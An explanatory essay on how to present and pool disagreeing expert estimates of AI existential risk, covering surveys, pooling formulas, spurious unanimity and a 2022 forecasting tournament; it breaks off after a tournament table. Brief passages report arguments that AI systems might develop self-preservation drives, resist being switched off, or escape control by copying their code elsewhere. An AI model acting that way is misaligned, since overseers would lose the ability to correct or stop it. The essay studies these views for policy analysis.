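# Presenting disagreement among AI risk experts without averaging it away

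## What the experts disagree about and what a decision maker needs from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two well-known computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts this probability (informally called "p(doom)") at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Governments take advice from people on both sides. Whoever writes up that advice has to decide whether to average the views, combine them into one careful sentence, present them side by side, or look for the premises that produce the disagreement.

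In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote on social media that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The reason he gave was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in the House of Commons about the dangers of AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A minister who knew only Hubinger's figure would not have known that other researchers put the risk near zero. Darren Jones, a former minister, wrote to Burnham that the debate ran from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", and that governments must step in "either way".

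On 29 November the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham, who read its conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. The institute's staff "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement on four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The quoted sentence gives no probability, and readers can't tell from it whether the staff share one uncertain view or hold opposing views with some confidence. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026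 gives slightly more detail. It records that experts disagree on "when, if ever" AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk, because it is unknown how quickly the necessary capabilities will advance and whether AI systems would use them, but it doesn't say which experts hold which views on either question.

### How a belief becomes a number

Eliciting a probability means getting someone to state a belief as a number. The questioner describes an event, ideally with a deadline, and chooses the form of the answer. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The 1,321 people who answered this wording of the question could give any percentage. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents were randomly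 assigned one of three versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

The form of a question can matter more than that. For a public event at Harvard University, organisers adapted the 2023 question, added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges to tick. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. Most of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also lists the changed wording and the ranges as possible causes. A questioner can also fix the probability and ask for a date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from more than a decade ago in which respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence.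 Together, the three years roughly show the range of dates each respondent expected.

The median and the interquartile range summarize a group's answers. The median is the middle answer when all of them are listed in order. The interquartile range covers the middle half, from the answer a quarter of the way up the list to the answer three quarters of the way up. If eight experts said 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 60%, their median would be 5%, halfway between the fourth and fifth answers. Their interquartile range would run from 0.75% to 30%, and the high answers would raise their mean, the ordinary average, to about 16%. Eight other experts who all answered between 4% and 6% could have the same median. The real survey resembles the scattered group, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

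All of these summaries describe disagreement between forecasters, which is different from uncertainty, the doubt one forecaster has about their own estimate. A person who says 10% may think that anything from 1% to 40% would be defensible, and five people who all say 10% may each feel that way. Disagreement and uncertainty can also move in opposite directions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question, requesting a best estimate and a 90% interval from each. The newer models' best estimates were closer together (a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, against 5.5 for the older ones), but their upper bounds were higher, so the stated uncertainty was greater. The median estimate across all the models was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than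 the researchers'. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. An official who asks a chatbot how large the risk is will probably get a figure near 10%.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, admits in an interview that nobody yet knows how to elicit very small probabilities well (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The difference between estimates of 0.1% and 1% may therefore partly reflect how people handle small numbers, as well as what they believe about AI.

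### Six things to disagree about

Published figures differ partly because experts are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Hubinger's figure concerns extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his remark beside estimates of extinction. We can't tell from these two figures whether Amodei is more worried than Hubinger.

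Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts experts who expected AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027 with experts who expected it to be an important but normal technology. Someone in the second group can accept every argument about the dangers of superhuman systems and still see little to do about those dangers this decade.

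What follows if capabilities do grow is a separate question, on which LeCun and Yampolskiy differ widely. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs both men's reasoning from long podcast interviews. LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that filters out manipulation by other AI systems, much like a spam filter, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require software with no bugs for a century or more, that a system able to rewrite itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, and that there is no second try after an existential mistake. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

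LeCun's case also rests on his view that society has responded to every past technological breakthrough with countermeasures. The same kind of dispute comes up over jobs. Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the displacement will correct itself without government action.

People can reject each other's kind of argument before considering its content. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. This dispute fits a distinction Field borrows from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between an engineering approach that starts from problems visible in present systems and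 a philosophical approach that reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that no current system resembles. Outsiders find it hard to judge between the two. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to do so in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had long relied on objections that specialists had answered years before, and he still does not know how worried he ought to be.

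Finally, experts can differ about what matters morally. The clearest example from Koçak and colleagues concerns AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion service, points to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepts the measurements but doubts that relief from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters here, so more data would not settle their disagreement.

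Different kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. Better data can correct a mistaken fact, a shared definition can settle a dispute over words, and a well-chosen test can provide evidence about a causal claim, while a conflict of values usually ends in bargaining. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast debate on existential risk is mainly about forecasts and causal beliefs, which is fairly encouraging because evidence can in principle help resolve both. Their material is limited because it comes from a single programme and language models supplied the premises that speakers left unsaid. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements implicit, compared with 9% of their factual claims, so an adviser who records only what experts state outright will tend to miss disputes over words and values.

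### Field's survey of why experts differ

Severin Field surveyed experts by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 replied, or about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, about ten people at most, worked in AI safety. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, then read one of four short articles, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

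Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The evidence for the two clusters is a set of correlations between statements. These show which beliefs tend to occur together, but not whether the respondents form two separate groups or a continuum with most people somewhere in the middle.

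The averages by profession are more informative than the labels. The groups hardly differ on whether self-preservation drives will emerge: safety researchers average 3.71 out of 5, academics 3.35 and industry staff 3.36. They differ more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, where safety researchers average 1.29, academics 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. This second claim therefore looks like a better candidate for a contested assumption, meaning a premise on which experts differ and whose truth would noticeably change their conclusions about risk. It is only a candidate because the sample includes so few safety researchers. Field also found agreement across the groups, with 77% of respondents saying technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and only 17% saying safety work often wastes time.

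Field attributes the split to unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goal. (The 21% that Field's abstract reports as having heard of the term are those who knew it well or fairly well.) Similarly, 58% barely knew "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

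There are reasons to doubt that teaching people these concepts would close the gap. About 40% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised but standard machine-learning topic, so not knowing a specialist term is common among experts and need not mean much. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People may also become worried first and then read the literature. Reading the articles barely changed anyone's views, though it took only a few minutes. Karger describes a 2023 project in which sceptics and worried participants spent much longer on the subject, perhaps 50 to 100 hours. They came to understand each other's arguments but converged very little.

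### Four tests for a useful answer

If the numbers are so shaky, a government might prefer to do without them. Karger thinks that would be a mistake. Participants in hearings and workshops on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, he argues, but they rarely say what figure they start from. A published set of probabilities lets a reader say "I am much less concerned than these people" and then ask what either side has missed. He compares it with inflation, for which American economists have collected professional forecasts since the 1960s, so that anyone can see how expectations shift. He concedes that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers, and that an analyst who explains the important mechanisms is easier to use. A reference probability is a place to start an argument, and the people who supply it have to supply more than the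 number. After reading the result, a decision maker should be able to answer four questions:

1. How wide is the split, and what shape does it have?
2. Which assumption drives it?
3. What evidence would move each side?
4. Does the split change the choice?

The width of a range of estimates can mislead when reported alone. An interquartile range from 0.1% to 25% might come from experts spread evenly between those figures or from two camps with nobody in between. If there are two camps, a minister needs to hear from both.

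A list of the topics on which experts differ doesn't answer the question about assumptions, because experts may argue at length over a premise that has little effect on anyone's estimate. An adviser has to find the premise that contributes most to the gap between their estimates, and ideally say how much of the gap would remain if everyone agreed on it.

Asking experts what evidence would change their estimates turns a contested assumption into something a government can watch for. Forecasters call a question a crux if they expect its answer to change someone's estimate of the risk. Some experts may reply that no such answer will arrive in time. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, takes roughly that position in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). A minister who accepts it has to decide while the experts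 still disagree.

Whether the split changes the choice depends on the safety measure. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L, and a measure costing c removes a fraction r of that probability. The measure is worth its cost when p is above c ÷ (r × L). If L is 1,000 units and the measure halves the risk, a measure costing 0.1 units breaks even at a probability of 0.02%, so both the sceptics in Karger's project, at 0.1%, and the worried participants, at 25%, should want it. If it costs 1 unit, the break-even probability rises to 0.2%, and only the worried participants should want it. Jones's "either way" may therefore hold for cheap steps, such as better measurement of what AI systems can do, but fail for something like the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed in the United States. The calculation is harder if the camps also dispute r, which they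 may well do, because somebody who believes that people can always switch an AI off will expect little extra protection from a costly rule.

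## Averaging forecasts, and what the average hides

The usual response to a split among experts is to pool their forecasts, which means combining their probabilities into one with a formula. When the experts differ by a factor of a hundred, the result depends largely on which formula is used.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned camp put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical camp put it at 0.12%, close to the rounder figures Karger gave in his interview. With equal weight on each camp, the ordinary average is 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds, another respectable formula, gives 1.7% from the same forecasts, about a sixth of the ordinary average.

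### How the formulas work

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasts, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the reasoning with someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one of the two is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. Differences among very low estimates hardly affect the linear pool. If the sceptical camp cut its figure a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the average of the two camps would still be about 10%.

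The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, so a few wild ones have little effect on it. But it can be unstable when experts split into two camps. If eleven people say 20% and ten say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If one of the eleven switches to 0.12%, the median drops to 0.12%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst first converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The analyst then multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. For the two camps, √(0.25 × 0.0012) is about 0.017, or 1.7%. Odds suit this method because evidence multiplies them. Suppose everyone agrees that a discovery should quadruple the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after pooling, but the arithmetic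 mean of probabilities gives 25% if the camps update first and 31% if the analyst pools first.

The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to very low answers. The hundredfold cut that left the arithmetic mean at 10% would lower the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.17%. Very low answers are also the least reliable, because very small probabilities are hard to elicit.

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. It corrects for caution in a group whose members each hold only part of the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) give an example in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. Two intelligence analysts start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to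 40%. Any ordinary average lies between 30% and 40%, but an analyst who knew both facts would go above 40%. If the two facts are independent signs of war, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating on evidence) gives 84%.

Extremizing would not have corrected these two analysts' pooled estimate. Their evidence had moved them up from 5%, but the formula moves estimates away from 50%, so an exponent of 2.5 lowers their pooled estimate to 17%. The same exponent turns the AI camps' pooled estimate into 0.004%, a thirtieth of the sceptics' own estimate.

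All of these formulas except the plain median can weight experts unequally, and the best-known way to set the weights is the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each quantity, they give low, middle and high figures (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). If an expert judges their own knowledge well, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figures, 5% above the high ones, and 45% in each of the two bands between. A calibration score measures how closely the results fit that pattern, and an information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Analysts have used the method for volcanoes and ageing dams, where suitable seed questions exist. No one has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and skill at predicting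 next year's AI benchmarks may not carry over to it.

The choice of forecasters can matter far more than the formula used to combine their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind, and teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. An average over every expert who answered a survey is more like the team of 274, and nobody can say which ten experts are best at forecasting extinction.

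### The case for averaging

Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By this measure, the arithmetic mean of a group's forecasts can't do worse than the average member, because its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Its advantage therefore grows with the disagreement. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the errors of the two AI camps will be 0.04 and almost zero, an average of 0.02, while the error of the 10.1% pool will be 0.01. If one does happen, the camps' errors will average 0.82 and the pool's will be 0.81. The pool can do much worse than the best member, but somebody who has no idea which expert is best should prefer it to picking one at random.

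Results from real forecasts support this. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared formulas on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered. The plain geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did best. Medians were also more accurate than typical individuals on the near-term questions in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, using the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean reduced the average squared error from 0.138 to 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the arithmetic mean's error to 0.122.

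These results don't settle which formula to use for AI risk. When every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by less than three percentage points, so ordinary questions barely test how the formulas handle camps as far apart as 20% and 0.12%. Most questions that resolve also don't test anyone's whole picture of the future.

Friedman and Zeckhauser defend the single number on different grounds, arguing that a leader who has to act can't avoid using one. In spring 2011 President Barack Obama was deciding whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. At a meeting in March, the head of the CIA team put the probability that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, put it at 60%, most people at about 80%, and some at 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion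 offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and treated the odds as roughly even. After the raid, he called it a "55-45 situation" on television (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser compare Obama's position to a choice between two urns that look the same. One holds 40 red marbles in every hundred and the other holds 80, and drawing a red marble wins a prize. A player who can't tell the urns apart has a 60% chance of winning and should bet as if there were a single urn with 60 red marbles in every hundred. Betting as though the chance were lower means treating the worse urn as the likelier one, which contradicts the assumption that the player can't tell them apart. A range of probabilities therefore implies a single probability, whether or not the adviser states it. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the implied probability is 69%, well above the president's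 estimate.

Friedman and Zeckhauser don't insist on equal weights. They would discount the lowest estimate because it came from a "Red Team" told to argue against the prevailing view, and the team leader who said 95% may have grown attached to the case. These judgements require knowledge of the people and the evidence, so they want the analysts to make them. A president who receives only a range has to combine the estimates privately, and people under pressure tend to lean towards caution or settle on 50%. The same applies to any minister who receives a range for AI risk.

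*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes this reading of Obama's 50/50. It describes a president who had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and who later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The objection has some force as a point about what a number conveys, but it doesn't show how to choose between raiding and waiting without implicitly weighting each possibility.

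The urn argument depends on Friedman and Zeckhauser's assumption that the analysts had all seen roughly the same intelligence. They use the example of the neighbouring countries to show how averaging fails when analysts have seen different evidence. They also want advisers to report how far an estimate might move if the government gathered more information. Suppose a minister is given an estimate of 10% in two different years. In the first year, no foreseeable research could change the estimate, while in the second, a test due within months will move it to 20% or to almost zero. The same probability can justify acting at once in the first year and waiting for the test in the second.

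### Testing the average against a decision

The break-even rule from the previous section shows when the choice of average matters. The table applies it to four measures that would each remove the whole risk, ranging from very cheap to very expensive.

| Break-even probability | Sceptical camp (0.12%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.7%) | Arithmetic mean (10.1%) | Concerned camp (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
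| 0.01% | act | act | act | act |
| 1% | don't act | act | act | act |
| 5% | don't act | don't act | act | act |
| 15% | don't act | don't act | don't act | act |

If the measure breaks even at a 0.01% risk, both camps support it, and a minister can ignore the split between them. At 1%, the camps disagree about the measure but the two averages lead to the same decision, so using either average would hide a real dispute. At 5%, the averages also lead to different decisions, so the policy would depend on which one a civil servant chose. The 2023 AI Impacts survey raises the same problem within a single group. A policymaker who used its median of 5% would reject a measure that breaks even at 10%, while one who used its mean of 16.2% would accept it.

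The weights matter as much as the formula. Under the linear pool, a measure that breaks even at 5% is justified if the concerned camp gets a weight of at least about 25%. Under the geometric mean of odds, the camp would need about 71%. The linear pool is better for a minister who thinks one of the camps is basically right but can't tell which, because it gives the expected loss directly. The geometric mean makes more sense when each person holds a separate piece of evidence. The AI camps seem closer to the minister's case, since they spent many hours on each other's arguments and still disagreed. But choosing the linear pool doesn't justify giving each camp a weight of one half. If an analyst counted the sceptics as two schools of thought and weighted all three groups equally, the pool would drop from 10.1% to 6.7%.

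Averaging also creates a political difficulty. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that burdensome policies in particular need an explanation. Its example is a restriction on openly released AI models, which would make companies and users give up something valuable because of a speculative risk. In the table, the averages don't change the decision on measures that impose little burden, because everybody already wants them. They make a difference only for the more burdensome measures, where officials most need to give reasons, and an average above 5% isn't a reason that either camp holds.

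### When agreement is false

Experts can also agree on the final number for opposite reasons. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI systems to develop goals that nobody intended and people to then fail to stop those systems. Expert A gives the first premise a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.1, assuming the first is true. Expert B gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both multiply their figures and get 9%, so the mean and median are 9% and the interquartile range is zero.

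If an analyst instead averages the experts premise by premise, each premise gets a probability of 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 25%. Using the geometric mean of odds gives the same result, because A's odds of 9 and B's odds of 1/9 cancel out, which again leaves each premise at 0.5.

The extra risk comes from averaging the second premise separately. If the linear pool covers both premises together, the first has a probability of 0.5 and the two jointly have 0.09, so the second, given the first, must have 0.09 ÷ 0.5, or 0.18. That is much closer to A's figure than to B's because, if AI systems did develop unintended goals, A would have predicted it and B wouldn't, so A's opinion about what comes next would deserve nine times the weight of B's. Separate averaging gives B's alarm as much weight as A's opinion, even though B considered that situation unlikely to arise.

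The 9% is calculated correctly, but it is a poor briefing, because a government that recorded the two experts as agreeing wouldn't expect them to disagree about new evidence or a new safeguard. If a test next year showed an AI system pursuing goals of its own, and both experts accepted the result, A's estimate would rise to 10% and B's to 90%. If a shutdown system could reduce the chance of failing to stop a rogue AI to 0.1, it would make no difference on A's figures but would cut the risk from 9% to 1% on B's.

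The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes an international organisation that offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that a backward way of life will disappear. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient without disturbing their traditions. Mongin holds that their unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge, since the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

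A short formula explains how this happens. Suppose one policy leads to outcome c if some event occurs and to outcome d if it doesn't, and a rival policy does the reverse. For a person who gives the event probability P and values the outcomes at U(c) and U(d), the first policy's advantage is

(2P − 1) × (U(c) − U(d))

The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so someone who thinks the event likely and prefers c will vote with someone who thinks it unlikely and prefers d. In the same way, experts could all back a licensing law for AI, some because they expect it to stop dangerous systems and others because they expect it to be ineffective and to keep stricter laws away.

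Mongin's other example, about an urn, applies directly to pooling. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Each person then tells an observer how probable it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Anyone who drew white says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean are all 10%, and extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 lowers it to 0.4%. But only someone who drew white would say 10%, so both must have drawn white, and the observer can be certain that the number is even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference and correct themselves. This is a reason for members of an expert panel to exchange evidence before anyone pools their numbers.

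The same trouble arises with yes-or-no votes. A panel of three might vote on the two premises about AI. One member accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each premise wins by two votes to one, yet two of the three members reject the conclusion that catastrophe will follow. Building on this puzzle, known as the discursive dilemma, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it admits every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike.

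Mongin (2008) relaxed the last of these requirements and found that the only rules left were dictatorial, meaning they copy one member's opinions. He blamed the demand that a group adopt whatever its members unanimously accept, and compared the result to spurious unanimity. Combining preferences leads to similar impossibility theorems, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes those for choices under ambiguous probabilities to the same cause.

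Economists' forecasts are a milder, real example. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the American economy, first overall and then assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The overall forecasts were fairly close together, but those that assumed rapid progress were more spread out. A finance ministry that saw only the overall forecasts would think its advisers agreed, and would discover their disagreement only once AI was progressing rapidly and it most needed their advice.

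### Pooling a chain of six steps

The order of averaging and multiplying matters even more when an argument has more than two premises, as many arguments about AI risk do. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in existential risk about six steps between the invention of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and catastrophe. The steps came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The pooled answers were 97.2% for strong incentives to build such systems, 72.8% for safe versions being harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 62.5% for nobody deliberately ordering a catastrophe. The last three were 85.1% for the systems gaining the opportunity to do great damage, 57.0% for their growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, and 87.2% for this being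 an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six pooled answers gives 18.7%.

Bates thought this figure misleading. The essay's own method, which comes from a paper on why we see no aliens, picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or more. Multiplication causes this skew. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and the sixth answer can't raise it because no answer can exceed 100%. Bates summarised the 5,000 products by their geometric mean of odds, which gave a risk of 1.6%.

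Readers of the online version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, asked for other summaries of the same answers, and Bates supplied several of them.

| Way of combining the 42 people's answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average answer to a direct question about the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
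| Random combinations of answers, then arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, then geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Random combinations of answers, then geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The two results of 9.7% match because the average product of independent random picks equals the product of the averages. The other results in the table depend on the analyst's choices, and the highest figure is about fourteen times the lowest. Bates acknowledged that almost every respondent thought the risk was above the published estimate of 1.6%. Dropping the most extreme tenth of the answers, as a reader suggested, raised that estimate to about 7%.

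One commenter used a bet to object to the final step. Suppose you have an even chance of facing a 1% or a 49% probability of winning, and a bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance at about 9%, at which you would refuse the bet. This repeats the urn argument, which seems right for anyone who has to choose an action. Bates didn't defend the geometric mean very hard, and replied that the spread of results matters more than any summary of it.

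That reply makes a good point about decisions. Bates compares the situation to buying a house whose annual risk of fire is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired it. A sensible buyer finds out who did the wiring before paying for insurance based on the average risk, which isn't the house's actual risk. But it isn't clear that the 5,000 products describe possible worlds as the two electricians do. Another commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss. The other thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless and doesn't know which. Only the second has reason to investigate which case is true, but the survey would record both answers as 50%. The spread of the survey's answers measures disagreement between people, and Bates treated it as uncertainty about the world.

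The random combinations also include views that neither A nor B holds. Their answers can be combined in four ways, giving conclusions of 9%, 81%, 1% and 9%. The two 9% conclusions come from mixing A's answers with B's, and the average of all four is 25%, the same mistaken figure as before. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when a person's answers to different steps are related, which they usually will be.

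Even a perfect method of pooling forecasts would keep the structure of the chain of steps being forecast. Adding a step can only lower the product, so a model in which many things must all go wrong tends to give low answers, while one with many separate routes to disaster tends to give high ones. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of a model that treats safety as a series of protective layers, arguing that someone with no opinion about each layer should reach a higher probability of doom than first appears, because of the way the layers depend on one another. Experts who disagree about a model's structure can't express that disagreement by giving different probabilities for the same steps.

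### When to keep the experts apart

In the 1996 article *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, climate and energy researcher David Keith pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. Ten people who learned the same model from the same teacher provide little more evidence than one, but an equally weighted pool counts them ten times. Keith advised asking first whether the disagreement affects the decision. There is little need to combine the judgments if it doesn't, and if it does, a combined figure hides the disagreement that the decision maker has to judge.

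Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, reached a similar position in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He thinks that when experts share a basic understanding and differ over the value of some quantity, combining their judgements makes sense. When they have different models of how the world works, he recommends running the policy analysis separately with each expert's judgements to see how much the results differ.

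The camps in the AI debate mostly belong in Morgan's second group. The sceptic at 0.12% and the worried expert at 20% differ because they expect different things of AI systems and of the people trying to control them, not because they are making the same estimate with different amounts of error. For decisions that can't wait, an analyst can still give a minister the 10.1%, labelled as a linear pool with equal weights. The analyst should also give each camp's own figure, the policy that figure would support, and each camp's probabilities for the premises, so the minister can see that A and B disagree.

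## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

An analyst who wants to show each camp's own figures needs answers to the same question, with the same definition and deadline. Interviews and social media posts rarely provide these, but forecasting tournaments usually do. In a tournament, people give probabilities that are later scored against events. The scores might show whose forecasts deserve more weight, which no averaging formula can do by itself. To collect such forecasts on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and has regularly surveyed a panel since 2025.

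### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 were experts on threats to humanity, about 30 of them on AI. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. They wrote down their reasons, and each team summarised its members' arguments for high and low figures. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants that these explanations should "persuade others to change their views".

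Organisers usually reward forecasters for accuracy, but they can't check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes. For deadlines after 2030, the institute instead used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers most accurately received the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasons.

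The median forecasts for AI were as follows, where a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
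| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

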